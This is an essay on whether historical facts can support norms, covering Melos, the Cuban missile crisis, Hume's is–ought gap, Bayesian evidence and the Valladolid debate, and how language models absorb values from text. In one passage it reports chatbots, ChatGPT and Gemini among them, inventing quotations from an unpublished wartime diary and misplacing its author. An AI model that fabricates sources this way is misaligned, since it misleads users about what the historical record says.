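# What a learning system can and cannot conclude from history about how to act

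## What a lesson of history is and how a language model might draw one

A lesson of history is a conclusion about how to act that someone claims follows from past events. Historians and politicians have drawn such lessons since antiquity. Language models, which learn most of their abilities from human writing, now give advice based on the same history. Two readers can draw opposite lessons from one event, such as the Athenian attack on Melos, which politicians still use as an example.

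In 416 BCE, during the war between Athens and Sparta, Athens and its allies sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers against Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral. Thucydides presents the negotiations as a conversation in *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss whether the attack was just, because they thought justice applied only between parties of equal power, and they told the Melians to submit and pay tribute. The Melians refused, trusting in the gods and Sparta. They surrendered after a siege that lasted into the winter. The Athenians killed the men of military age, sold the women and children as slaves and settled 500 colonists on the island.

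Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, find their basic principle in Thucydides's Melian dialogue. According to the Commonwealth Round Table's summary, John Mearsheimer and others hold that international law binds only where it suits powerful states, and that the fate of the Melians, who foolishly resisted, confirms this. Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace draws the opposite lesson from the same book in *The Warmongers Are Getting History All Wrong*, a response to American officials who had spoken of "iron laws" of power. He argues that Athens turned from a leader that other cities accepted into an empire that coerced them, and that this change ruined it. The classicist Morley observes in *Thucydides Traps* that people who read Thucydides this way often hint that the realists stopped at the end of the dialogue and never got to the Athenian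 defeat at Syracuse.

The two camps agree that Melos fell and that Athens later lost the war. They disagree about what a strong state should do now about a weak one. This raises the question of whether the historical record (the surviving texts and traces of past events, including the judgments their authors passed on those events) settles any conclusion about what anyone ought to do, or whether readers with different starting assumptions can keep drawing opposite lessons from it indefinitely. The question is the same for a person with a library and for a language model trained on one.

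### Four steps from sources to a norm

A maxim such as "great powers should not bully small ones" rests on four steps of reasoning: from surviving sources to facts, from facts to causes, from causes to a forecast about a new situation, and from that forecast to a rule about how to act. Any one step can fail even if the others are sound. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, has led to disputes about every step.

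A lesson of history can rest on incomplete sources. President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. The Turkish half of the trade was left out of the public agreement and stayed secret for more than 25 years. An essay from Oxford University Press (2017) argues that Americans therefore believed, wrongly, that Kennedy had won by standing firm, and that this false lesson led Lyndon Johnson to disaster in Vietnam. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center quotes Johnson in 1964 crediting "great American firmness and good sense" for turning back Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. The quotation shows that he used the lesson in public, but it is harder to know whether it influenced him or only helped him justify a decision he had made for other reasons. As more documents came out,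 historians also moved from seeing the crisis as an American victory to seeing it as what Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, calls a "dangerous draw".

People can agree on the facts of an event and still disagree about its causes. The United States almost certainly had far more deliverable nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, by some estimates seventeen times as many. But The National Interest's *Lessons from the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that scholars disagree about whether this superiority helped make the Soviet leader Khrushchev back down. One crisis cannot settle the question, because nobody can rerun October 1962 with equal arsenals.

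The next part of a lesson is the forecast. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the interviewer asks whether the Cuban missile crisis offers a basis for negotiating a deal with Iran. The interviewee thinks it does, because a diplomatic compromise settled the crisis. But someone could accept that account of 1962 and still doubt that it offers a basis for a deal with Iran, because they think Iran differs from the Soviet Union in important ways.

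Philosophers of science call the problem in these three steps underdetermination, which means that the same evidence fits incompatible conclusions equally well. The problem is common, and new evidence can reduce it, as the opening of the Kennedy papers did.

Moving from a forecast to a norm is a different kind of step. Suppose everyone agreed that a compromise with Iran would hold, that it would prevent a war, and that it would leave the Iranian government stronger than a confrontation would. A reader who cares most about preventing war will conclude that the United States should offer the compromise, while one who cares most about weakening that government will conclude that it should not. They agree on every descriptive statement, meaning every statement about what happened, happens or will happen. They disagree about a normative statement, one about what ought to be done or what is good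 or bad, and no further document from 1962 would resolve that disagreement. The claim that no set of purely descriptive statements entails a normative one is called the is–ought gap, and it goes back to David Hume. To draw a normative conclusion from facts, a reader needs a bridge premise, an added assumption that links facts to norms, such as "practices that last are good" or "a state should do what preserves its power".

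Patrick's lesson from Athens relies on a premise of the second sort. Patrick argues that coercion is a mistake because it ruins the state that practises it. If Athens had kept its empire for another five centuries, the argument would have lost its main support, but the Melians' complaint that the attack was unjust would be just as strong. The two readings of Melos are therefore less directly opposed than they look, since a person who cared only about survival could advise the weak Melians to yield and the strong Athenians to hold back.

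### Historians on learning from the past

Cicero summed up the old confidence in such lessons when he called history the teacher of life, *historia magistra vitae*. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck traced the use of the phrase in a 1967 study, translated as *Historia Magistra Vitae* (2004). For Cicero, history was a collection of examples that an orator could use to instruct an audience, and Koselleck finds that this idea lasted almost unbroken into the eighteenth century. It survived partly because people could use it to support opposite conclusions. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne used histories to show that every generalisation breaks down, while his contemporary Jean Bodin used them to find general rules. Both uses assumed that human nature and human circumstances stay much the same. That assumption justified forecasts, since a policy would have the same results in Berlin as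 in Athens if nothing fundamental had changed.

By 1811 some of the people who used the formula had stopped taking it seriously. Koselleck retells an anecdote of Friedrich von Raumer, then secretary to the Prussian statesman Hardenberg. An official named Oelssen wanted to print paper money to pay the state's debts, and no argument changed his mind. So Raumer asked whether he remembered what Thucydides had written about the evils of too much paper money in Athens. Athens had no paper money, but Oelssen didn't want to look unlearned, so he agreed that this experience was very important and gave way. Koselleck remarks that Oelssen yielded to a formula rather than an argument.

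In the preface to his first book, in 1824, Leopold von Ranke acknowledged that history had the task of judging the past and instructing the present, but he declined that task for himself. His own work, he wrote, "seeks only to show what actually happened" (*Excerpts from Selected Works*). This statement later became famous as the programme of a new, scientific history, although Eskildsen points out that it was not especially original and followed a tradition among academic historians of the Enlightenment. Of the four steps, Ranke proposed only to establish facts and connect them.

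Hegel, lecturing in Berlin in the same decade, had a more sweeping objection. He told his students that experience and history teach that nations and governments have never learned anything from history. The first edition of his *Philosophy of History* appeared in 1837, after his death, and its editor worked largely from listeners' notes. *Learning from History* (2014) reproduces a longer passage in which Hegel gives his reason. He says the circumstances of each era are so particular that people can decide only from within the era itself, and that a pale memory of similar conditions has no force against the present. He was attacking the step from causes to forecast, but his objection is also, awkwardly, a generalisation from history. Koselleck makes this point about earlier doubters such as Frederick the Great, who had concluded from experience that examples teach no one.

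Koselleck's explanation of why the old idea lost its hold around 1800 begins with a change in German usage. From about 1750, writers replaced *Historie*, which mainly meant an account of events, with *Geschichte*, which mainly meant the events themselves. At about the same time, they stopped speaking of histories in the plural and began to speak of history as one thing. Separate histories can supply examples, but a single process that moves forward happens only once. Philosophers in the 1760s and 1770s were starting to describe this process as progress. The French Revolution then seemed to go beyond all earlier experience. When Chateaubriand, in exile in 1797, set out to compare it with older revolutions in the traditional way, he found that by night events had overtaken what he had written during the day.

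This is good evidence that educated Europeans, especially Germans, lost faith in examples, but weaker evidence that they were right to. People still often quote Thucydides, which suggests that the loss of faith was never complete. This was not Koselleck's final view either. Langewiesche (2021), in *Historische Anthropologie und Sprache bei Reinhart Koselleck*, asks whether his later work on historical forecasting restored the idea of history as the teacher of life.

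In *What Is History?*, the British historian E. H. Carr argued that many observable facts contradict the claim that people learn nothing from history. He gave an example from the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, where he was a junior member of the British delegation. He recalled that everyone there believed in the lessons of the Congress of Vienna a century before, which a Captain Webster had explained in an essay. Carr remembered two: that it was dangerous to ignore national self-determination when redrawing the map of Europe, and that it was dangerous to throw secret papers into the waste-paper basket. The delegates accepted these lessons without question and acted on them.

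But the story shows only that people draw lessons and follow them, which perhaps only Hegel had denied. In Carr's own best example, following a lesson led to disaster. The Bolsheviks knew that the French Revolution had ended in a Napoleon, so they mistrusted Trotsky, who seemed most like him, and trusted Stalin, who seemed least like him. They had the facts about France right but misjudged which resemblance mattered.

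Carr is more persuasive on forecasting. If two or three children in a school develop measles, one can expect the disease to spread without knowing which child will catch it next. He thought historical generalisations work the same way, as conditional guides rather than predictions of particular events. Times Higher Education's *Mullahs and kulaks* criticises this practical approach, objecting that Carr wanted historians to discount accidental causes because they are of no use to policy. A historian who did that would be deciding what counted as a cause by whether it offered a lesson.

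The American historians Will and Ariel Durant made a more modest case for learning from history in *The Lessons of History* (1968). In the first chapter, they acknowledge that knowledge of any past event is incomplete and probably inaccurate, that historians reveal their preferences even in their choice of adjectives, and that accelerating change makes it increasingly risky to draw conclusions about the future from the past. They proceed anyway, content with probabilities, and hope that readers may learn enough "to bear reality patiently". This defence concedes most of the sceptics' points, and it does not explain how to get from probabilities to a norm for how to act.

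### How a language model meets the record

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train it on a large collection of documents. At each position in a document, the training procedure looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that actually comes next, and computes a penalty of −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of words. A model with only this training is called a base model.

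The penalty measures how well the model predicts a text, regardless of whether the text is true or good. If one document quotes the Athenian envoys saying that the weak suffer what they must, and the next calls the envoys criminals, the model improves by predicting both statements. Given the opening of a realist essay on Melos, a good base model will produce the realist lesson, and it will produce the other lesson if given the opening of an essay like Patrick's. In both cases it predicts what a certain kind of writer would conclude. This doesn't settle which conclusion, if either, the model would act on.

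Most people use only aligned models, which are base models that developers have trained further to give answers that people or other models rate highly. In the common method, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. "Aligned" here means only that the model's answers fit the ratings the developers collected. When an aligned model states a lesson of history in confident terms, the norm in that lesson could have come from at least two sources, the judgments in the training documents and the preferences of the raters and the people who instructed them.

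Next-word training and training for approval probably both favour the present. Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* argues that next-word training treats every word alike, so recent ways of thinking dominate because most online text dates from the last few years. It adds that training for approval selects for the present "even more aggressively", because models are trained to be helpful and harmless as people now understand those words. The essay offers an argument rather than a measurement, and its one test was informal. When several systems were asked to explain, in terms a Viking would have recognised, why someone would sail across the sea, they gave Romantic ideas about sublime nature. Researchers have since tried to remove this bias by building vintage models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date.

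### Selection and judgment in the record

Even a model that gave every surviving century equal weight would learn from an uneven record. No Melian account of the siege survives, and readers know of the negotiations only through Thucydides, an Athenian. Few defeated peoples had an enemy who recorded them as carefully. History & Policy recounts that he was a general who arrived too late to save an allied city in 424 BCE, that the Athenians voted to banish him, and that he used his exile to gather testimony from both sides.

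Digitisation involves a second round of selection from the historical record. *The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) argues that training data is an archive, and that like any archive it reflects decisions about what was worth recording, what institutions could digitise and whom they trusted, decisions that were overwhelmingly Western and Anglophone. In June 2025 Waddington, a historian at Leeds, asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practice, which mainstream environmental scholarship documents at length, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. When Waddington challenged them, the systems supplied the missing material. It must therefore have been available to them from the start, and the failure was in selecting what to include in an ordinary answer.

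Sometimes a language model has no access to the document it is asked about. Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, describes the diary of a 16-year-old Japanese schoolgirl, Setsuko S., which her family printed privately in 2019 and which is not online. In August 1944, far from the fighting, she read newspaper reports of mass suicide among Japanese civilians on the island of Saipan, and wrote that she hoped to be no weaker than the women who had died there. Sand asked three chatbots what her diary said about Saipan. DeepSeek answered that it knew of no such source. ChatGPT gave invented quotations. Gemini placed her on the island during the battle, gave her an opening line from an unidentified soldier's diary, and described her as moving from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment". One quick test cannot establish how often this happens, but a reader of Gemini's version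 would take away a lesson about disenchantment with war, which the real entry does not express.

The historical record is also full of praise and blame, and much of it was written to provide them. Bede, the eighth-century English monk, justified writing worldly history by saying that it offered examples to imitate or to fear, and a German encyclopaedia of 1748, which Koselleck quotes, defined histories as a mirror of virtues and vices. Modern historians are more reticent, but Carr thought that their interpretations "always involve moral judgements". His example was the industrial revolution in Britain. Historians describe the peasants driven off the land and the children in the factories, but virtually all of them treat industrialisation as a great and progressive achievement. Carr had never heard of a historian who said that, given the suffering, it would have been better not to industrialise.

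A model trained on those books learns from sentences that both describe the events and judge them. The is–ought gap concerns purely descriptive statements, and the historical record has always contained judgments as well. If a model condemns the killings at Melos, it may be repeating the many commentators who condemned them, without inferring anything from the killings themselves. The training text also includes the envoys' speech and the work of its modern admirers, and next-word training provides no rule for choosing between their view and the commentators'.

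## Whether statements of fact can entail or support a norm

The judgments in the historical record do not close the is–ought gap by themselves. "Most later writers condemned the killings at Melos" is a descriptive statement about writers. A reader who concludes from it that the killings were wrong has added a premise, either the writers' norm or the assumption that whatever most later writers condemn is probably wrong. The remaining question is whether facts can entail a norm, or at least be evidence for one, without such an addition.

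### What Hume wrote

Hume's remark about "is" and "ought" fills one paragraph at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He was arguing there against philosophers who thought reason alone could discover right and wrong. He asks the reader to imagine an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that overtops and kills its parent. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous child to a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling, so the blame can't come from the relation. He then argues that observers who examine a wilful murder from every side find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is its vice. They find the vice only when they look into themselves and find a feeling of disapproval.

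In a famous paragraph, Hume wrote that every system of morality he had read began with ordinary reasoning about God or human affairs, in sentences joined by "is", and then switched without notice to sentences joined by "ought". Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he wanted these writers to explain how they could deduce it from entirely different relations, a deduction that "seems altogether inconceivable".

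Hume demands a reason here but does not prove that none exists. He also does not deny that facts matter to moral decisions, or that people can tell virtue from vice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century interpreters took him to be claiming that an "ought" cannot be logically derived from an "is", which R. M. Hare called Hume's Law. Others think he ruled out only demonstrative proof, so that facts could still make moral conclusions probable. A third group thinks he was describing how people first acquire moral ideas. On their reading, someone who already has those ideas can infer that a trait is a virtue from facts about how observers respond to it, as Hume himself often does. In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu takes the strictest view, drawing a parallel with Hume's argument about induction to conclude that Hume excluded every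 inference from "is" to "ought", including probable ones.

People may never agree on what Hume meant, but they can still test both the claim about deduction and the claim about evidence.

### Prior's dilemma and Russell's answer

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that the claim about deduction is false. He needed only two rules of elementary logic. Any statement D entails "D or N", whatever N may be, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. And "D or N" together with "not D" entails N. *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden 2025), a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name, sets out Prior's example. Let D be "tea-drinking is common in England" and let N be "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". D alone entails that tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

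Is that "or" statement normative? If it is, a fact about tea has just entailed a normative statement, and the argument has crossed the gap in one step. If it is descriptive, then add the further descriptive statement that tea-drinking is not common in England. The two together entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, and again descriptive premises have produced a norm. (The premise about tea is false, but that doesn't matter, because the question is only what follows from what.)

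One solution, which Russell and Greg Restall adopted in 2010, is to put "D or N" in a third class of mixed statements, neither descriptive nor normative. But "D or N" is logically equivalent to "if not D, then N", and a conditional from a fact to a norm has the form of a bridge premise. A version of Hume's Law that doesn't cover whether facts entail bridge premises omits the most important case. Russell later accepted this objection, which she credits to Peter Vranas, and her 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment* defends a version in which every statement is either descriptive or normative.

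Russell gives a compact form of the proof in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. She begins with a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could be, one of which is the actual world. At least one of them is marked "superb", which means that everything in it is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that *q*" is true when *q* holds in all the superb worlds. A norm shift changes which worlds are marked superb and nothing else. Russell calls a statement normative if some norm shift can turn it from true to false, and descriptive if none can. She classifies a set of premises in the same way, by whether a norm shift can make at least one of them false when all of them were true.

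Her theorem is that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if the conclusion stays true under every norm shift of every arrangement in which the premises are true. To prove this, suppose the conclusion fails that condition. Then the premises are true in some arrangement, and some norm shift of it makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they remain true after the shift. The shifted arrangement therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises don't entail the conclusion.

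This answers both halves of Prior's dilemma. In the first half, the "or" statement about tea and New Zealanders counts as normative, and the fact about tea entails it, but only through the exception. As long as tea-drinking is common, the "or" statement is true whichever worlds are superb. It would be just as true if it ended "or all New Zealanders ought to be knighted". In the second half, the premises are "not D" and "D or N". Because "not D" rules out D, the truth of "D or N" depends entirely on N. A norm shift can therefore make it false, so the premises were already normative.

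The exception also covers a more serious challenge. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that if they are right, "she cannot do it" entails "it is not the case that she ought to do it", which looks like a step from a fact to a norm. In Russell's system the step is valid, because an act that happens in no possible world happens in no superb one, whichever worlds are marked superb. By the same reasoning, whatever is necessary is obligatory. Vranas's *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (2010) had presented this result as a reason to reject Hume's Law outright. Russell keeps the law and lists these cases as its limit. The limit's one practical use for a reader of history is to rule out obligations to do the impossible. If Sparta could not possibly have reached Melos in time, it is false that Sparta ought to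 have rescued the island. But the record usually shows only that people did not do something, not that they could not.

An exception this broad suggests that the theorem may be empty. Humberstone observes in *A Farewell to Fragility*, a long critical notice of the book, that the same form of theorem would support a silly barrier against inferring "something is white" from "everything is white", with that valid inference excused under the "unless" clause. Russell's defence is that the clause requires the conclusion to survive every shift as well as follow from the premises. Humberstone also notes that the proof never uses the assumption that the conclusion is normative. The result is simpler and arguably more useful without it. If descriptive premises are true in an arrangement, whatever they entail stays true under every norm shift of that arrangement. Suppose a realist and a critic of Athens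 accept the same facts and differ only in their standards. Anything those facts entail is then true by both standards, so deduction from the facts can never favour one reader over the other.

None of this implies that norms are matters of taste. Russell proves similar barriers to inferring universal statements from particular ones, and statements about the future from statements about the past. Pigden points out that nobody concludes from these barriers that universal statements or forecasts are neither true nor false. He also considers the view that moral facts depend on other facts, so that two situations could not differ morally without differing in some other way. He argues that even if a conditional such as "if an act has these features, it is wrong" is necessarily true, it is not true by logic alone. A bridge premise may therefore be correct, but it needs support from something other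 than the rules of deduction.

### Searle's promise

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), John Searle tried to derive an obligation from an ordinary social fact. He started from the statement that Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars". Given normal conditions (Jones speaks the language, is not acting in a play, and so on), it follows that Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay. He is therefore under that obligation and, other things being equal, ought to pay. Searle thought that every step relied on facts or the meanings of words, and that none needed a moral principle from outside. He classed promises with marriages and home runs as institutional facts, which exist only because people follow the rules that create them.

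Hare and Antony Flew replied in the same year that the argument depends on accepting the institution. An anthropologist can accurately report that the code of duelling obliged an insulted gentleman to issue a challenge, and still think that nobody ought ever to have fought a duel. "Jones promised" can be the same kind of report. It then entails only that Jones has an obligation under the rules of promising, which is another descriptive statement. To conclude that Jones has a real obligation, the speaker must also endorse those rules, which adds the bridge premise that people ought to do what the practice of promising requires.

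Searle has a point about language, since someone who calls an utterance a promise in everyday life normally accepts the practice of promising. This makes the bridge premise easy to overlook, but the argument still needs it. Many words in historical writing raise the same difficulty. Calling the killings at Melos a "massacre" usually condemns them as well as describing them, so a reader who then concludes that the killings were wrong is only repeating a judgment the word already expressed.

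### From entailment to evidence

Being unable to deduce a norm from history would matter less if history could make one norm more probable than another. The past doesn't entail the future either, yet people rightly act on forecasts. The usual way to measure support is Bayes's rule. After an observation, the odds on one hypothesis against another equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

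Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.7 to the norm that strong states ought to spare neutrals, and 0.3 to the norm that strong states may do whatever keeps them strong. She then reads that Athens killed the men of Melos. A norm states what ought to happen, and the Athenians could ignore a correct norm as easily as an incorrect one, so she assigns the killings the same probability, say 0.2, whichever norm is correct. Multiplying each norm's probability by 0.2 gives 0.14 and 0.06, and dividing each by their sum, 0.20, returns 0.7 and 0.3. If she treats every other event in Thucydides the same way, her probabilities for the two norms won't have changed by the end of the book.

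Her reasoning breaks no rule of probability. Anyone can assign probabilities to the possible courses of history and to the possible basic norms, and treat the two as independent. The combined probabilities are then consistent, and no event changes the probability of any norm.

If a reader treats a moral claim and historical events as connected, the events can count as evidence for the claim. Suppose he starts with even odds that slavery is wrong. He thinks worldwide legal abolition had a probability of 0.9 if slavery is wrong and 0.3 if it is not, perhaps because he believes the injustice of slavery helps explain its abolition. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and his probability that slavery is wrong rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Another reader starts at the same odds and accepts every fact about abolition, but thinks the economic and political causes would have worked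 equally well whatever the moral truth. Her likelihood ratio is 1, so her probability stays at 0.5.

The figures 0.9 and 0.3 are a numerical bridge premise, and other bridge premises would make the same record support the opposite conclusion. Someone who believes that practices which last are good might give slavery's survival for thousands of years a probability of 0.9 if slavery is permissible and 0.3 if it is wrong. Their probability that slavery is wrong would then fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Someone who held both premises, and treated the two observations as independent given either answer, would return to 0.5.

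Doctors estimate likelihoods like these by checking a test against patients whose condition they have established in some other way. But to measure how often wrongful institutions disappear, a historian would first have to know which institutions were wrongful. A reader could reasonably start from cases on which everyone already agrees and extend the rate to disputed ones, but the norms would then come from that agreement and not from the record of events. A reader who stays at 0.5 is not neutral either, since equal likelihoods are also an assumption about how facts and norms relate.

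The standard Bayesian answer to worries about starting assumptions is that enough data will outweigh them. For example, a coin might land heads either 60 per cent of the time or 50 per cent. One person starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the 60 per cent hypothesis and another at 99 to 1 against it. Each head multiplies the odds on that hypothesis by 1.2 and each tail multiplies them by 0.8. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the combined multiplier is more than 500 million, and the sceptic now favours the 60 per cent hypothesis by more than five million to one. The initial disagreement hardly matters, because the multiplier keeps growing while the starting odds stay fixed.

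That growth depends on the two hypotheses giving different probabilities to what people observe. If the probabilities are equal, each observation multiplies the odds by 1, so even a trillion observations leave them unchanged. The general theorems about shared data have the same limit. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who agree about which events have zero probability will almost certainly come to agree in their predictions as shared evidence accumulates. But two readers of history could assign the same probabilities to every war and election and still disagree forever about what anyone should do. A larger training set does not help a language model with this problem either. Researchers have proved a related result about inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

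Once a norm is in place, however, evidence matters a great deal. Two advisers who agree that a state should do what preserves its power can still disagree about whether coercion ruins empires, as Patrick says it ruined Athens. Their hypotheses imply different probabilities for what happened to other empires, so more history can bring their views closer. Many apparent disputes about values are probably at least partly factual disputes of this kind.

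### Filling in missing norms by coherence

A language model doesn't need to derive norms from facts alone if it already has many norms from its training text. It might then extend them to cases the text doesn't cover and correct the ones that don't fit with the others. Queloz examines this hope in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* He begins with a 2024 remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested that models can overcome gaps and errors in their data because there is a "relatively simple web of truth" that connects true things but not lies.

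For facts, Queloz thinks the idea is sound in principle. Truths about the world are consistent (they don't contradict each other) and cohesive (some can be inferred from others). He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid has one X, in the left-hand square of the middle row. If somebody deletes "the X is not in the third column" from a list of truths about the grid, a reader can recover it from four others: there is exactly one X, it is not in the top row, it is not in the bottom row, and it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. Cohesion also helps expose errors. A detective who hears a well-rehearsed false story from several witnesses can expect it to contradict, sooner or later, something the evidence has firmly established.

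Norms may lack this structure. Queloz draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that there are several basic values, which often conflict and have no common unit for weighing one against another. For example, being truthful can require saying something unkind. Unlike conflicting beliefs about geography, at least one of which must be false, conflicting values can both be genuine, and a person who acts on one can reasonably regret the loss of the other. A model that treated the conflict as an error and discarded one of the values would represent human values less accurately. If norms are only loosely connected, the model also can't reliably infer a missing norm from related ones.

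Developers can at least train a model to represent such conflicts. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model trained on 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 generated for 31,000 situations. For a case such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates 100 considerations, discards the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and scores the rest for relevance and for whether they support or oppose the act. But the relevance score reflects how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value more than how much the value matters to the person deciding. If GPT-4 left out an important consideration, Kaleido has no consistent system of norms from which to infer it.

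The blogger apxhard, in *Large Language Models are Evidence Against the Fact Value Distinction*, is more optimistic. Apxhard argues that every sentence expresses values, because people choose which facts to write down and which words to use, and that the success of language models suggests they have learned a shared structure of value. The first claim is plausible and fits the historical record, which mixes description and judgment. But if every text carries its writer's values, then models that learn values from text are not deriving them from purely descriptive premises, so their success does not refute Hume's Law. Moreover, these models have learned what writers value, and a reader can accept that writers hold those values and still ask whether they were right.

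Queloz's argument depends on pluralism, which many philosophers reject. Utilitarians think that only well-being is valuable in itself, and the psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that people must make their values "clear and consistent" before putting them into machines. Even pluralists can agree that norms have some structure, since judges regularly extend principles from old cases to new ones. Queloz claims only that values are partly unsystematic and that coherence helps less the more unsystematic they are.

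Even if the utilitarians were right about the structure of value, coherence alone would not determine which norms to adopt. A utilitarian and a realist who cares only about a state's survival can each hold a consistent set of norms. Queloz suggests that when two webs of factual belief are equally coherent, developers could break the tie by giving special weight to sources certified as authoritative. A developer who did the same for norms would have to decide whose moral judgment counts as authoritative, which is itself a normative decision.

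## Conquest: the Valladolid debate of 1550–1551

Two people can accept the same moral authorities and still draw opposite conclusions from the same events. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, Charles V, the Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, halted Spanish conquests in the Americas in April 1550 because he had moral doubts about them. He then summoned a commission (junta) of theologians, lawyers and officials to Valladolid to hear two speakers. Both were Catholic clergymen who argued from the Bible, the Church Fathers, Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, and both wanted the peoples of the Americas to become Christians.

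One member of the junta, the Dominican friar Domingo de Soto, wrote a summary for his colleagues. In the version printed in Las Casas's *Colección de las obras del venerable obispo de Chiapa* (1822), Soto writes that the junta wanted to know which laws would let preachers spread the faith in the New World, and bring its people under the king, without burdening the king's conscience. The laws also had to fit a 1493 papal bull that had granted the Spanish crown its rights there. Soto remarks that neither speaker addressed this general question. They argued only about whether Spain could lawfully subdue the Indians by war first so that missionaries could then preach to them.

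Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who defended such wars, was a royal historian and a translator of Aristotle. He had never been to America. Bartolomé de las Casas had lived there for years and at first had a share in the encomienda, a system that placed Indians under Spanish masters as forced labourers. He gave up his share, became a Dominican friar and later a bishop in southern Mexico, and spent decades at court campaigning against the conquest.

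Sepúlveda and Las Casas presented their cases separately. Sepúlveda spoke for three hours in August 1550, and Las Casas then read out a treatise over five sessions. Sepúlveda used Soto's summary to answer twelve of Las Casas's objections, and Las Casas wrote twelve replies before the junta met again in April 1551. Most of what readers know of the exchange comes from the edition that Las Casas himself had printed in Seville in 1552. *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes, 2023) compares this edition with two manuscripts and finds that Las Casas sharpened his insults for print and rewrote part of his last reply.

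### Four arguments for war

Sepúlveda first argued that the Indians deserved war as a punishment for idolatry and other sins against nature. He cited Deuteronomy, where God has the Israelites destroy the peoples of Canaan in war for their wickedness. Las Casas accepted that this had happened and that God had ordered it, but replied that the order applied only to the Canaanites, partly because God had promised their land to Abraham. He added that the same book forbids the Israelites to abhor the Egyptians, who were also idolaters. He said that Christians should marvel at such episodes but not imitate them.

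Las Casas still needed examples of his own. One was Jesus's rebuke of two disciples who asked to call down fire on a Samaritan village that had refused to receive him. In his tenth reply, Las Casas argued that since good and wise people had declined to do something in such cases, we should decline to do it too. He stated this bridge premise openly and defended it by saying that virtuous people stay closer to reason and know better what to do. The premise also gave him a rule for choosing among examples, which was to rank the conduct of Christ and the apostles above everyone else's.

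Sepúlveda next argued from Aristotle that people who are slow-witted and servile by nature ought to obey those who are wiser, and he held that the Indians were such people. Las Casas mostly disputed the claim about the Indians. He said they had rulers, laws, houses and crafts, and learned grammar, logic and music quickly when friars taught them. He counted them as barbarians only in the sense that they spoke an unfamiliar language. He also applied the rule to Sepúlveda's own ancestors. An ancient historian had written that the Spaniards were barbarous and savage until Augustus conquered them, and Las Casas asked whether Sepúlveda would have thought it right for the Romans to divide them among tyrants and work them to death in the mines.

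Sepúlveda also argued that war made conversion easier, because missionaries could preach effectively only to people whom soldiers had subdued. He compared the Indians' resentment to that of a delirious patient towards a doctor or an unruly boy towards a teacher, who should carry on regardless. Las Casas answered that the comparison came from Augustine, who was writing about heretics. The Church could discipline heretics because they had been baptised, he argued, but it had no such authority over people who had never joined it. He added that robbery and killing would teach the Indians to hate Christianity.

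Lastly, Sepúlveda argued that war would save innocent people from human sacrifice and cannibalism. Las Casas accepted that the Church had a duty to protect the innocent. But he said that a war would kill more of them than it saved, and that one must choose the lesser of two evils.

### Facts, causes and norms in dispute

The sharpest factual dispute was over how many people had died. Sepúlveda claimed that the Indians of New Spain, the Spanish colony in Mexico, had sacrificed more than 20,000 people a year, so that thirty years of Spanish rule had saved 600,000. Las Casas replied that the true figure was fewer than fifty a year, since otherwise the Spaniards would not have found the land so full of people. This is a poor argument, because a country of several million could lose 20,000 people a year, well under one per cent, and still look crowded. Las Casas also countered Sepúlveda's 600,000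 by saying that twenty million Indians had died since the Spaniards came.

They also disagreed about which witnesses to trust. Sepúlveda relied on the chronicler Oviedo, and Las Casas objected that Oviedo had himself taken part in the plunder. But Las Casas was not a detached witness either. Alvira and Cruz Prados, in *Naturaleza y cultura en la determinación del derecho*, argue that he exaggerated the cruelties and idealised the Indians to leave no excuse for war. They note that other missionaries, including the Franciscan Motolinía, also doubted his account.

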